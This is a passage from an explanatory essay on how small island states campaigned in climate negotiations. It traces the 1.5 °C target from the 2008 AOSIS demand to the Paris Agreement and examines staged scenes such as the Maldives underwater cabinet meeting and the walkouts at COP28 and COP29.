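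Their other reply has been to change what they call themselves, and many governments now prefer "big ocean" or "large ocean" states. The Pacific scholar Epeli Hau'ofa had argued in 1993 that outsiders saw tiny islands in a far sea, while Pacific people had long known a large "sea of islands" that they travelled and used. Global Issues' *The Takeaway* (2026) reports that Tuvalu called itself a "large ocean" state at the General Assembly, noting that it has about 26 square kilometres of land but is responsible for some 750,000 square kilometres of ocean. Teo also described work to build raised, flood-free ground on Funafuti. The new name presents these governments as having property and duties, and therefore as unlikely to leave.

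### What a campaigner has to choose

Anyone who makes this kind of argument has to decide whether to appear mainly as a victim or as an agent. Victims get a hearing they could not otherwise command, which matters a lot for countries with no market or army to offer. But the listeners then decide what help to give, and may feel that sympathy was enough. An agent can make demands and refuse bad offers, but others will ask what it is doing itself and treat it as one more government with interests. For example, a state that describes itself as the steward of 750,000 square kilometres of sea invites questions about how it manages them.

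The leaders of 2026 mostly present themselves as both victims of the harm and agents in the remedy. Ligaiula (2026), in *Forum Chair and Palau President Whipps demands climate justice*, quotes Whipps at a meeting in Fiji that October: "We are not asking for charity." He wanted grants instead of slow finance and debt, and he wanted them fast enough to protect communities. Claiming both roles seems the best position available, because the claim of innocence justifies the demand and plans such as Tuvalu's raised ground show what the money would do.

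It is harder to argue both that the loss is certain and that it is avoidable. Calling it certain helps a country that wants compensation or a legal guarantee for its people, but it gives up the premise that others can prevent the harm, and with it much of the reason to cut emissions for the islands' sake. Calling the loss avoidable preserves that reason, but campaigners then have to say what would prevent it and revise their answer as each limit is passed.

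Putting a date on a prediction is particularly risky. Storlazzi's team projected that, under its worst scenario, Roi-Namur would lose its drinkable groundwater before 2030, which people will soon be able to check. If a campaigner has said an island will be underwater by then and it has grown instead, opponents will use the growth to dismiss the salt in its wells too. Gayoom tied his prediction to a sea level rather than a year, and no measurement since 1987 has contradicted it.

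## Choosing a number: how 1.5 °C went from slogan to treaty text

At the COP in Poznań in December 2008, AOSIS told climate negotiators for the first time how much warming its members could accept. In slides that Philip Weech of the Bahamas presented for the group, AOSIS (2008) asked governments to keep warming below 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. The same slide listed five other targets: a greenhouse gas concentration well below 350 parts per million, a global peak in emissions by 2015, a global cut of more than 85% by 2050 and, for industrialised countries, cuts of more than 40% by 2020 and more than 95% by 2050. Of the six targets, governments wrote only 1.5 °C into the Paris Agreement seven years later.

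### Half a degree below the accepted limit

The 1992 Convention set no temperature limit, but governments gradually settled on 2 °C. Forster's *1.5°C* traces the figure to the American economist William Nordhaus, who claimed in the 1970s that more warming than this would take the planet beyond anything a human civilisation had experienced. By 1990 scientists were saying that the risk of extensive and unpredictable damage would rise quickly above 2 °C. The European Union proposed it as a maximum in 1996, and most large emitters had accepted it by the 2009 Copenhagen conference.

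AOSIS wanted to know whether it should accept 2 °C too. According to Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target*, it commissioned the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, a German centre, to study the effects of that much warming. Tuvalu's former negotiator said the work made it clear that a rise above 2 °C would be "disastrous" for his country, and Tuvalu decided to support a limit "well below" 1.5 °C. The choice of exactly 1.5 looks more like diplomatic rounding than a scientific result, because studying the dangers of 2 °C can't establish whether 1.7 or 1.3 would be tolerable. The world had already warmed by about 0.8 °C, which made a limit of 1 °C very hard to argue for, and 1.5 was the obvious round number between 1 and 2.

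### A slogan from the Caribbean

In *Why 1.5C matters*, James Fletcher, St Lucia's environment minister during the Paris talks, and his science adviser, Bill Hare, trace the phrase "1.5 to survive" to the Poznań talks. The better-known version, "1.5 to stay alive", spread in 2009, when Grenada chaired AOSIS. In a press release carried that September by Solomon Times (2009), Grenada's UN ambassador, Dessima Williams, presented it as the mantra behind the group's whole approach to the negotiations.

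Caribbean artists and governments then spread the slogan through music, merchandise and events. Stabroek News' *New song spotlights climate threat to small islands* (2009) reports that a Barbadian performance poet, Adisa "AJA" Andwele, recorded a song with the slogan as its title and offered it as a free download. By December the slogan was on badges, T-shirts and stickers, and the Caribbean Community, the region's intergovernmental organisation, was using it for an event in Copenhagen. DFID's *Hot from the '1.5 to survive' camp at COP15* (2009), a blog post from the British aid ministry, suggests that readers may already have seen the merchandise at the Commonwealth summit a month earlier.

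The islands were also recruiting governments. The Least Developed Countries (LDCs), a UN category for the poorest states, joined the demand in 2009, bringing the number of supporting countries to about 80. Several LDCs are landlocked, including Niger, where heat damages harvests. A limit on temperature could therefore unite countries that a limit on sea-level rise would have divided. The demand had less scientific support than the press release implied. The release quoted the economist Nicholas Stern and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Both were talking about 350 parts per million, and neither quotation mentions 1.5 °C.

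### A mention at Copenhagen and a review at Cancún

At Copenhagen, AOSIS and its allies wanted a limit of 1.5 °C. Tuvalu's call for it caused what Webster describes as a "furore", because China and India, like the rich countries, did not support the figure. A lower limit leaves less carbon for everyone to burn, including countries still industrialising, so the demand split the developing countries' coalition.

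A small group of leaders negotiated the final text in private. Mark Lynas, a British writer, was in the room as an adviser to the Maldives. He wrote in the Taipei Times (2009) that a Chinese delegate insisted on removing 1.5 °C, and that the Maldives' president, Mohamed Nasheed, fought to keep it with the support of the British prime minister, Gordon Brown. "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" Nasheed asked. Lynas was working for one side and blamed China for the failure of the whole conference, so his account calls for some caution. But the final wording does look like the result of such a fight.

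In the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), leaders agreed to hold warming below 2 °C. They mentioned 1.5 °C only in the last paragraph, which called for an assessment by 2015 that would include "consideration of strengthening the long-term goal". The Accord also had little formal standing. Some developing countries objected that the process had been undemocratic, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) records that after a night of argument the COP agreed only to "take note" of the Accord.

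The islands had asked for a 1.5 °C limit and a 2015 review on the same slide, and at Cancún a year later they got a formal review. The COP adopted 2 °C as its goal but also recognised the need to consider strengthening it "on the basis of the best available scientific knowledge", including in relation to 1.5 °C (decision text in The World and Japan Database, 2010). The review was to run from 2013 to 2015. Bolon, in *1.5 to Stay Alive*, credits AOSIS under Grenada's leadership with securing it. The islands had again failed to replace the 2 °C goal, but governments that disliked 1.5 °C could no longer keep it off the agenda and would have to discuss it with scientists present.

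Outside the talks, people almost stopped mentioning 1.5 °C. In October 2015, Common Dreams (2015) noted that several popular outlets had just published articles on the 2 °C target without mentioning 1.5 °C. That month, Caribbean musicians, poets, journalists and negotiators relaunched the slogan in Castries, St Lucia, with Fletcher as patron (Williams-Raynor, 2015, in *Countdown to COP21*).

### The expert dialogue

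Most of the review took place in the structured expert dialogue, a series of meetings between June 2013 and February 2015 where delegates questioned scientists face to face. The UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) records over 70 experts, about 260 questions from governments and more than 330 answers. This suited small delegations better than bargaining did, because a delegate from an atoll state could ask as good a question as one from China, and the answers went into a UN document.

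Few researchers had studied a world at 1.5 °C, so the IPCC's experts could not answer much of what the islands wanted to know. They used the risks of the next few decades, when warming would be somewhere around 1.5 °C, as a rough guide to the risks of staying at that level. They also rated each main risk from very low to very high, and estimated that going from 1.5 to 2 °C would raise it by half a step on average. The difference was clearest for polar regions, high mountains, the tropics and low-lying coasts. At 1.5 °C, up to half of the world's coral reefs might remain, and sea-level rise might stay below a metre. The experts found the difference much harder to assess for farming and human societies.

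Two officials, one of them Zou Ji of China, ran the dialogue and wrote its conclusions. They called the science on 1.5 °C "less robust" than the science on 2 °C and warned that the lower limit would cost more and depend more on removing carbon dioxide from the air. But they also advised governments to stop thinking of 2 °C as a "guardrail" up to which everyone is safe, and to think instead of a "defence line" that they should push as low as possible. They suggested "keeping warming well below 2 °C", and the words "well below 2 °C" were in the Paris Agreement by the end of the year.

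AOSIS used the report at a session in Bonn in June 2015, where it asked for a recommendation to strengthen the goal to 1.5 °C. *2013-2015 review* (Chiew, 2015) records the responses. The LDCs, Botswana, Bhutan and Colombia, speaking for a group of Latin American countries, supported the request. Brazil wanted the decision to mention how difficult 1.5 °C would be. China wanted a procedural decision that summarised the process and listed gaps in the information. Saudi Arabia attacked the evidence, saying it was not enough for IPCC authors to "give their value judgment". Deciding how much risk is too much is indeed a value judgement, but as an oil exporter Saudi Arabia also had an obvious interest in leaving the goal alone. According to *1.5*, a campaigners' newsletter from Climate Action Network, Saudi Arabia was still trying to block clear conclusions when the Paris conference opened, with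 support from Oman and China.

*1.5 To Stay Alive?* (Benjamin and Thomas, 2016) nevertheless concludes that the 1.5 °C goal resulted mainly from this dialogue. That probably gives the dialogue too much credit, because the review was deadlocked and could not have secured any large emitter's consent. It did give the islands an official report that questioned the safety of 2 °C. In Paris, the main objection to their limit was that it was unrealistic, not that the islands did not need it.

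### The High Ambition Coalition

AOSIS went to Paris asking for a limit of "well below 1.5 degrees". The Climate Vulnerable Forum, which includes larger countries such as Bangladesh and the Philippines, broke with the G77 to call for 1.5 °C as well. Its spokesman, Saleemul Huq, counted 106 of the 195 countries in favour, a majority that could not decide the matter because the talks required consensus. "But there is no democracy here," Huq said in BusinessGreen's *Paris climate talks*, and he accepted that the demand was not realistic in these negotiations. He may have been too pessimistic. The Narwhal's *Global Leaders Fight for New 1.5 Degrees Warming Target at COP21* reports that Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who presided over the conference, was already speaking of keeping the rise below 2 °C "or even 1.5C".

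The 106 countries still needed rich countries and large emitters on their side. Tony deBrum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had begun sounding out other countries at a ministerial meeting in July, his negotiator Dean Bialek told King, a journalist at Climate Home. On 6 December, halfway through the conference, deBrum brought a group of ministers and lead negotiators together for dinner at an expensive Paris restaurant. They came from the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu, St Lucia, Grenada, Angola, Mexico, Colombia, Norway, the European Union and the United States, among others. They agreed that the talks were heading for a weak deal.

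The next day the chief American negotiator, Todd Stern, spoke publicly of a "high-ambition coalition". He was the first to use the phrase, according to the Philippine Inquirer article *What's behind movement for 'high ambition' in Paris?* On 8 December the EU announced an alliance with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states. The United States joined on the 9th and Brazil soon afterwards, followed by Canada and Australia. The coalition grew from roughly 15 countries to more than 100, according to law professor Maxine Burkett's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*, published by the Wilson Center.

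The alliance was informal. A government that wanted to join had to send someone to the Marshallese delegation's office to shake hands. "No emails," Bialek said. DeBrum asked supporters to back four things: strong recognition of a limit below 1.5 °C, a clear path to a low-carbon future, updates of national targets every five years, and support for developing countries that included $100 billion a year. The islands cared most about the temperature limit, while the EU was more interested in the five-year updates.

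China and India were resisting both the five-yearly reviews and stricter rules on reporting emissions. If the EU had pressed them alone, it would have restarted the old quarrel between rich and poor countries. With dozens of developing countries beside it, the EU could present the dispute as one between governments that wanted a strong agreement and those that did not. Brazil's arrival helped most, because Brazil normally negotiated alongside China, India and South Africa. The EU also had a reputation to repair, since the United States and China had ignored it when they settled the final text at the 2014 COP in Lima. Its climate commissioner, Miguel Arias Cañete, called the coalition a "masterplan" two days after the conference ended, and the European Commission's *UN climate conference* (2015) had already described it as "EU-led". The EU gave up little in return, since Cañete said it would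 not consider changing its own targets until 2020.

The World Economic Forum's *How the world got a climate deal* (2015) argues that the United States' decision to join the coalition brought 1.5 °C back into consideration and won the Americans the support of several influential developing countries. In exchange, they had to accept a mention of 1.5 °C in a text whose main limit was still 2 °C. Secretary of State John Kerry also offered $800 million in grants for adaptation, and the Americans separately secured wording that ruled out liability for climate damage. A Chinese negotiator, Liu Zhenmin, dismissed the coalition as "a kind of performance". Campaigners quoted in Scientific American's *Glimmers of a Climate Deal Emerge in Paris* complained that it had hardly spoken about finance. Even Tuvalu's Ian Fry, who had been at the dinner, said on the last day of the talks that his country was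 not part of the coalition.

AOSIS had asked for the 1.5 °C limit seven years before the High Ambition Coalition existed, so the coalition's present claim that its members wrote it is hard to accept. Others also worked on the text. St Lucia co-facilitated a part of the talks that Fletcher and Hare describe as pivotal, and they say they had strong support from the French. *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017) credits AOSIS, the Climate Vulnerable Forum, the coalition and others. Ourbak dealt with the low-lying countries for the French presidency, so he saw much of this himself.

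Bialek made a more modest claim than the coalition did, saying it had been "instrumental in opening some developed countries up to the idea of 1.5C". The coalition probably also protected existing wording. When Canada joined, its environment minister, Catherine McKenna, told The Narwhal that the draft contained both "well below two degrees Celsius" and "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5. On the final Friday night, several developing countries tried to remove ambitious passages, including the long-term goal, but by then they had to argue against more than a hundred governments, among them the United States and Brazil.

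### What Article 2 requires

Article 2 of the Agreement, as published by the UK government, states the aim of "holding the increase in the global average temperature to well below 2 °C" and "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C", both measured from pre-industrial levels. AOSIS had asked for "well below" 1.5 °C, but the final text applied that phrase to 2 °C.

International lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to make an effort. The treaty's phrase "pursuing efforts" creates a duty of effort, like a doctor's promise of proper treatment, which is not broken just because the patient dies. If warming passes 1.5 °C, that alone puts no government in breach. An accuser would have to show that a particular government had not made a serious effort, which is difficult because each government writes its own plan.

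In the Paris Agreement, "holding" warming to well below 2 °C sounds firmer than "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C, but both are collective aims, and no country has a fixed share of either. Article 4 sets out the clearest individual duties. Each country must prepare a plan for its emissions, submit a new one every five years and pursue domestic measures to achieve it, but it does not have to meet the target in the plan.

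Commentators disagree about the legal force of the 1.5 °C limit. Fa’amatuainu, in *Negotiating the survival threshold*, calls "well below 2 °C" the binding target and 1.5 °C an aspirational one, and Benjamin and Thomas also use the word "aspirational". Fletcher and Hare reply that big emitters tried and failed to reduce the limit to an aspiration, and they call it "legally binding". They are right that it belongs to a binding treaty and affects how courts read the duties in it, but the countries that signed the Agreement did not promise to achieve it. The climate scientist Andy Reisinger told RNZ that the International Court of Justice has since made 1.5 °C a central part of countries' obligations.

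Burkett objected on more practical grounds that the rest of the Agreement did not support the number, which made the 1.5 °C goal "almost entirely illusory". Governments agreed to peak emissions "as soon as possible" and, in the second half of the century, to balance what they emit with what forests and other sinks remove. Fletcher and Hare think this second promise makes the limit operational, but governments could keep that promise by reaching a balance in the 2090s, long after passing 1.5 °C. In the decision accompanying the Agreement (UNFCCC 2015), they also admitted "with serious concern" that their existing pledges for 2020 fell well short of what the temperature goals required.

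### The report that the islands' demand produced

The same decision invited the IPCC to publish a special report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and the emission pathways that would limit warming to that level. Myles Allen, who coordinated its opening chapter with Pauline Dube of the University of Botswana, recalls in *Why 1.5° C Matters* (2023) that questions about what the number meant "dominated my life for a couple of years". The report's main results compare the effects of 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming.

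| IPCC special report, 2018 | 1.5 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise by 2100, compared with 1986–2005 | 26–77 cm | About 10 cm more |
| People exposed to the resulting risks | Up to 10 million fewer than at 2 °C | Up to 10 million more than at 1.5 °C |
| Further loss of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, compared with 2010 | About 45% lower | About 25% lower |
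| Net zero carbon dioxide emissions | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |

The difference in sea level between the two limits is smaller than the slogan suggests. The range of projected sea-level rise at 1.5 °C is 51 cm wide, five times the gap between the limits. The figure of 10 million people covers coasts worldwide, uses the 2010 population and assumes no new defences. The range for 1.5 °C also includes 40 cm, the rise at which Roi-Namur's groundwater failed in the model, so an atoll could lose its wells even if warming stayed within the limit meant to protect it.

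The islands had a much stronger case on coral. About 10 to 30 percent of living reef would remain at 1.5 °C, and less than 1 percent at 2 °C. Atoll islands depend on their reefs for fish, new sand and protection from waves. But the outlook at 1.5 °C had worsened. Only a few years earlier, experts had told governments that up to half of the reefs might survive that much warming.

Limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires faster emission cuts than limiting it to 2 °C. On a typical path to 1.5 °C, the world's carbon dioxide emissions fall about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, compared with about 25% on a typical path to 2 °C. The 1.5 °C paths also involve removing between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century. The upper end of that range is more than twenty years' worth of current emissions.

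Climate Analytics' *Key Messages for Small Island Developing States* (2018) credits AOSIS's advocacy with both the limit in the Agreement and the request for this report. Hare co-founded Climate Analytics, a research institute that advises small islands, so it is hardly neutral, but the order of events is not in dispute. AOSIS made its demand in 2008, the expert dialogue found that the evidence was thin, and the Paris conference then asked scientists for more.

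### Was politics steering the research?

Critics can fairly ask whether research should follow a political target. In *A history of the 1.5°C target*, Cointe and Guillemot (2023) argue that 1.5 °C began as a political target and that the IPCC endorsed it by writing the special report. They call this a "codependency between climate science and politics". *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World*, an Atlantic article about their work, goes further and says that the number was a moral statement, not based on any scientific calculation.

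Governments understood how useful the IPCC's authority could be. At a meeting in Yokohama in March 2014, they had to approve a diagram showing how risks rise with temperature, and the draft had dotted lines at 2 and 4 °C. St Lucia, supported by Tuvalu, Jamaica, France and others, asked for a third line at 1.5 °C. Other delegates objected that this would amount to recommending a policy. The authors offered a line at every half-degree, but that did not satisfy everyone either, and the diagram was published without any lines.

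Although politicians chose the question for the 2018 report, they did not determine its findings. The report could have found that half a degree made little difference, and some of its findings were awkward for the islands, including the cost of meeting the limit and the losses that would occur even within it. Politics had also shaped the earlier research. Scientists knew so little about 1.5 °C in 2013 partly because governments had spent years asking them about 2 °C, which was no more a natural boundary than 1.5 °C.

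The objection is stronger on feasibility. If governments ask for pathways to 1.5 °C, modellers will look for some, and many of those pathways depend on large-scale carbon removal. Readers can then mistake a pathway that is possible in a model for a likely one. Cointe, quoted in the Daily Express, asks how "an almost impossible target" became the point of reference for climate action. It did so partly because a respected scientific body had described ways to reach it.

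The science also does not show that harm rises sharply at exactly 1.5 °C. The officials who ran the expert dialogue said it was unclear whether the risks between 1.5 and 2 °C rise gradually or include sudden jumps. Fletcher and Hare now say that scientists increasingly see 1.5 °C as a physical limit for avoiding major tipping points, but they also call it "a survival threshold, not a cost-free limit". The safest reading is that harm increases with every tenth of a degree and that the islands chose a defensible limit.

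### Why this number was usable

AOSIS had offered governments several other numbers, but 1.5 °C lasted partly because it was easier to understand. A target of 350 parts per million requires some explanation of atmospheric chemistry, while everyone has some idea of what a temperature is. The slogan "1.5 to stay alive" was also short enough to fit on a badge, and it expressed both what the islands wanted and what they feared. A negotiator who argued for 2 °C therefore had to explain why the extra half-degree was worth the loss of someone else's country.

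The 1.5 °C limit was also easy to put in a treaty. Governments already had a sentence about holding warming below 2 °C, so the islands could ask them to change one number rather than make a new kind of commitment. Meteorological agencies already measured global temperature, and anyone could follow the result. Because warming threatens farmers as well as coasts, the same number suited both Niger and Tuvalu.

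Countries could also accept 1.5 °C because it did not require any particular country to do anything specific. Industrialised countries had negotiated away the 20% cut in the 1994 draft protocol because each could see what it would have to do. A temperature limit applies to the whole planet, so the United States could accept "pursuing efforts" without closing any power stations, and the EU could join the coalition without changing its targets. Anyone copying the method should expect this trade-off, because a target that binds nobody in particular is easier to agree on but also easier to ignore.

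The world can also miss the limit in full public view, and although the number looks precise, people can still argue about when that has happened. The average temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Climate Analytics (2025) points out that the limit refers to warming over 20 to 30 years. The Met Office agrees that a single year above 1.5 °C does not breach the limit, but adds that the Agreement never formally defined how to measure a 1.5 °C world.

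The slogan makes this worse, because people who have heard "1.5 to stay alive" for years may conclude, once warming passes 1.5 °C, that the islands are finished or that the warning was false. Fletcher and Hare argue that the target "was never about feasibility; it was about safety", and that breaching it increases the duty to cut emissions. This is consistent, just as a speed limit still applies to a driver who has exceeded it. But the islands will have to make this argument to people who remember only the number, and it takes longer to explain than the slogan did.

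## Staging speeches and scenes at the talks

Island governments also tried to be heard by staging scenes that people would film and repeat. Seven became well known between 2009 and 2024. They differ most in whether anyone watching could grant what the islands wanted.

| Scene | Intended audience | Demand | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maldives cabinet meets underwater, 2009 | The press, and leaders preparing for Copenhagen | Carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million | Seven weeks before COP15 |
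| Tuvalu halts the plenary, 2009 | The chair and other governments | A formal group to negotiate a new protocol | Third day of COP15 |
| Kathy Jetñil-Kijiner's poem, 2014 | Leaders and the public | Nothing specific | A UN summit with no text to negotiate |
| Mia Mottley's speech, 2021 | Heads of government, especially of the G20 | $500 billion a year in new finance | Opening of COP26 |
| Simon Kofe's film, 2021 | A side event, then the public | Net zero by mid-century, 1.5 °C, money for loss and damage | During COP26 |
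| Anne Rasmussen's speech, 2023 | The presidency and other governments | Stronger wording on fossil fuels | Just after COP28 adopted its main decision |
| AOSIS walkout, 2024 | The presidency and rich countries | Consultation and guaranteed shares of finance | Hours before COP29 adopted its finance target |

### Two scenes in the sea

On 17 October 2009 President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives, his vice-president and 11 ministers held a half-hour cabinet meeting four metres underwater in a lagoon off the island of Girifushi. They used waterproof pencils to sign a plastic slate headed "SOS from the frontline". Nasheed was a qualified diver, but the other ministers had needed lessons. According to the Maldives President's Office, he told reporters as soon as he surfaced that if the Maldives could not be saved today, the rest of the world could not be saved tomorrow.

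The slate called for cutting carbon dioxide in the air to 350 parts per million, from 385. Nasheed's office said this would take a 40% cut in global emissions by 2020. The campaign group 350.org, which takes its name from the figure, was organising a worldwide day of action for the following week. Nasheed's office announced that 350 divers would protest in the lagoon at Malé that day and that an activist would sail a raft made of 350 plastic bottles.

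Nasheed also told the reporters that the Maldives would be the first country to adopt any amicable agreement reached in Copenhagen. That was probably a mistake, because leaders who could already count on his signature had less reason to offer him anything for it. The Copenhagen Accord contained neither the 350 figure nor binding emission cuts. Nasheed was among the leaders who drafted it, and the dive may have helped him get there. But Grenada's prime minister, whose country chaired AOSIS, also took part, so leaders could join the drafting by other means.

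Simon Kofe, Tuvalu's foreign minister, first agreed to record a statement for a small audience, at an event on climate and migration during COP26, the 2021 conference in Glasgow. SBS's *Tuvalu’s ‘underwater’ COP26 speech caught everyone by surprise, even the country’s PM* describes how he set up a lectern and flags in the sea, at a spot that used to be dry land, and managed about three takes before the rising tide began to shift the flags. The photographs his staff posted spread so widely that he decided to give a longer speech. He recorded most of it in a studio and kept the ending he had shot in the water. The film first shows him in a suit and tie, and the camera only later pulls back to show the sea around his legs.

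SBS reported Kofe's demands as net-zero emissions worldwide by mid-century, keeping 1.5 °C within reach, and finance for loss and damage. These were broad aims, not amendments to the negotiating text. At the last moment, governments weakened that text's wording on coal from "phasing out" to "phasing down", which Kofe called disheartening. He still believed that filming in the water had "only enhanced our message".

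### A poem and a speech to leaders

Kathy Jetñil-Kijiner, a poet from the Marshall Islands, performed a poem to a hall full of leaders at the opening of the UN Secretary-General's climate summit in New York on 23 September 2014, fourteen months before the Paris conference. In the poem, published in full in *United Nations Climate Summit Opening Ceremony* (Jetñil-Kijiner, 2014), she promises her seven-month-old daughter that nobody will lose their homeland. Like the Pacific Climate Warriors, she rejected the image of helpless islanders, with the line "no one's drowning, baby". Two campaign networks, the Global Call for Climate Action and Avaaz, helped arrange the performance, partly to reach people outside the hall.

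Connect4Climate reported that the General Assembly gave her a standing ovation. An Australian newspaper, the Goulburn Post, noted the tears in the audience and wondered whether they would lead to action. The summit was a poor test of that, because leaders had not come to negotiate and she did not ask them for a particular decision in the poem. The poem may have affected the mood before Paris, but nobody can trace any line of the Agreement to it.

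The poem also contained an error about other islanders. It apologised to the people of the Carteret Islands in Papua New Guinea and of Taro in Solomon Islands as if they had already become climate refugees. Six weeks later, Jetñil-Kijiner (2014) publicly apologised to Taro Islanders and Solomon Islanders for "a huge mistake", made "on a global scale". Such an error is riskier for a speaker with moral authority, because a large audience may never hear the correction.

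Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a much more specific request at the opening of COP26. In the text published by the Barbados Prime Minister's Office, she identified three gaps. Governments' existing pledges would lead to 2.7 °C of warming, rich countries were $20 billion a year short of the $100 billion they had promised, and only 25% of climate finance went to adaptation instead of half. She proposed that governments create $500 billion in special drawing rights each year for 20 years and put them in a trust to pay for the shift to clean energy. Special drawing rights are reserve assets that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) creates and distributes to its members.

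Mottley argued that $500 billion a year was affordable because it was only 2% of the $25 trillion that rich countries' central banks had created over 13 years. The comparison makes her plan look a little cheaper than it was, since it sets one year of spending against 13 years of money creation. Over 20 years the plan would cost $10 trillion. But the comparison did illustrate her point that these governments could find very large sums when they considered a crisis urgent enough.

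Most people remember other parts of the speech. Mottley called 2 °C "a death sentence" for a list of countries that included Kenya and Mozambique as well as island states, and told the leaders to "try harder". The headline in Global Voices' *Barbados prime minister Mia Mottley's defence of Small Island Developing States* called her "a regional rock star". The Glasgow conference could not have granted her main request, because only the IMF's members can create special drawing rights. The speech therefore served mainly as the public start of a campaign that she would have to pursue outside the COP26 negotiations.

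### Tuvalu stops the plenary

Ian Fry's intervention in Copenhagen on 9 December 2009 was less visually striking, but Tuvalu had prepared for it months earlier. Under the six-month rule that AOSIS had used in 1994, Tuvalu had submitted a draft protocol by June, as had Australia, Costa Rica, Japan and the United States. Fry presented Tuvalu's draft as an addition to the Kyoto Protocol, not a replacement. He asked for a contact group, a formal working group where governments would discuss it.

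Connie Hedegaard, the Danish minister chairing the meeting, proposed setting one up. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 9 December 2009* (2009) records that AOSIS, Costa Rica, Senegal and Kenya were among her supporters. India, China, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, Nigeria and others wanted informal consultations instead.

The opponents had a serious reason to resist a contact group. It would have had to consider all five drafts, as *COP 15 meeting suspended to resolve differences on legal outcome* (Chee, 2009) explains. The Japanese and Australian drafts would have created new commitments for developing countries and might have led to the end of the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only industrialised countries. China said it sympathised with some of the proposals but doubted the intentions behind others. The developed countries stayed silent and left the developing countries to argue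 among themselves.

A contact group needs consensus, so Hedegaard ruled that she could only consult informally. "This issue is too important for us," Fry replied, as quoted in ter Kuile's *Copenhagen day four*. He refused an informal process and said he would call for the COP to be suspended if procedure could not settle the matter. Hedegaard suspended the meeting. Climate Action Network's *A bold move in dark times* (2009) reports roars of applause in the hallways when Tuvalu came back that afternoon, though the campaigners also warned governments not to abandon the Kyoto Protocol.

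Fry had stopped the plenary, but the record for that day shows that negotiators continued to meet on finance, forests and emission targets. Legal Planet (2009), a law blog, judged that the dispute had not derailed "the real work". Tuvalu never got its contact group. On 12 December Fry made an emotional plea for a legally binding outcome, and Hedegaard promised that "no option will be taken off the table". A week later governments still had not agreed on how to discuss the five drafts, which passed automatically to the agenda of the next COP.

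His objection had more effect at the closing plenary on 19 December, when the Danish presidency asked the COP to adopt the Copenhagen Accord. Fry compared the money it offered to "30 pieces of silver" (Wild Singapore News, *Copenhagen deal passed amid condemnation, disappointment*, 2009). He also argued that the Accord had no scientific basis, no international insurance mechanism and no guarantee that the Kyoto Protocol would continue. Schneider (2009) counted seven countries, led by Tuvalu, that declined to accept the Accord. Their refusal was enough to prevent formal adoption, though governments that supported it could still sign up.

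### Samoa speaks after the decision

AOSIS went to COP28 in Dubai in 2023 demanding a phase-out of fossil fuels. Before the talks, The Conversation reports, its chair, Cedric Schuster of Samoa, said, "We will not sign our death certificate." The main decision, which concluded the first five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, only called on countries to transition away from fossil fuels. On the last morning, 13 December, the AOSIS delegates were still agreeing their response when the conference president, Sultan Al Jaber, brought down his gavel to adopt it. They walked in during the standing ovation that followed, RNZ (2023) reported.

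Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, AOSIS's lead negotiator, told him that the group was "a little confused about what just happened". She then read out the group's prepared statement, published in AOSIS's *COP28 Closing Plenary* (2023). She said that the decision did not ask countries to make their emissions peak by 2025, that it encouraged technologies that could undermine efforts to cut emissions, and that its paragraph on fossil fuel subsidies was "a litany of loopholes". She received a standing ovation too, according to BBC's *Small island states 'weren't in room' when deal agreed*, but the decision stood. Tina Stege, the Marshall Islands' climate envoy, told NBC New York that it was "shocking to us" that the islands were excluded when the decision was made.

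In Copenhagen, Fry had spoken while Hedegaard still needed everyone's agreement, and he had asked for something she could do on the spot. His opponents had to answer him before the plenary could go on. By the time Rasmussen spoke, the presidency needed nothing more from the islands. Delegates, including those who had resisted a phase-out, could applaud her without changing the text. When asked about a similar case a year later, Joanna Depledge, the historian of the Kyoto talks, told Climate Home News (2024) that overturning a decision after the gavel "would be a really big thing".

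The text might not have changed even if the island delegates had arrived on time. AOSIS had written Rasmussen's statement to be delivered before adoption, but did not threaten in it to block the decision. AOSIS praised "many good elements" and complained that the progress was only incremental, so Al Jaber could have thanked her and then brought down the gavel. But by arriving late, the islands clearly lost the chance to make him choose between negotiating further and overriding them in public.

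Part of the problem was that the bloc's thirty-nine governments have no charter and need time to agree on a position, and nobody in the hall was asking the president to wait while they did so. A campaign that depends on an objection at the end should keep a delegate in the hall, though even that doesn't guarantee the objection will be heard. At COP29 India told the presidency that it wanted to speak before any decision on finance, but the president adopted the decision without pausing.

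Rasmussen's speech did have one practical use. It put on record AOSIS's view that a disputed paragraph did not affect the special treatment small islands and the LDCs receive under the Paris Agreement. The islands can cite that statement if another government later reads the paragraph differently.

### The walkout in Baku

At COP29 in Baku, the islands walked out of the room. The conference had to set a new target for climate finance, and on Saturday 23 November 2024, a day after it should have ended, the Azerbaijani presidency showed delegations a draft with $300 billion a year by 2035. Michai Robertson, AOSIS's finance negotiator, said the presidency had consulted rich countries and large developing ones the night before, but not AOSIS or the LDCs. The two groups wanted guaranteed minimum shares, which the draft did not include. Climate Home News' *COP29 Bulletin Day 12* (2024) puts the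 shares they sought at $39 billion for small islands and $220 billion for the LDCs.

Evans Njewa of Malawi, who chaired the LDCs, told the meeting that "our sitting here means nothing to us" and walked out with his group, followed by AOSIS. Robertson later said that nobody had planned the walkout. Schuster quickly made clear that the islands wanted to come back. In a statement published by AOSIS (2024) and timed at six that evening, he said that they had left only the stalled finance discussions and remained committed to the process, but that the process had to include them.

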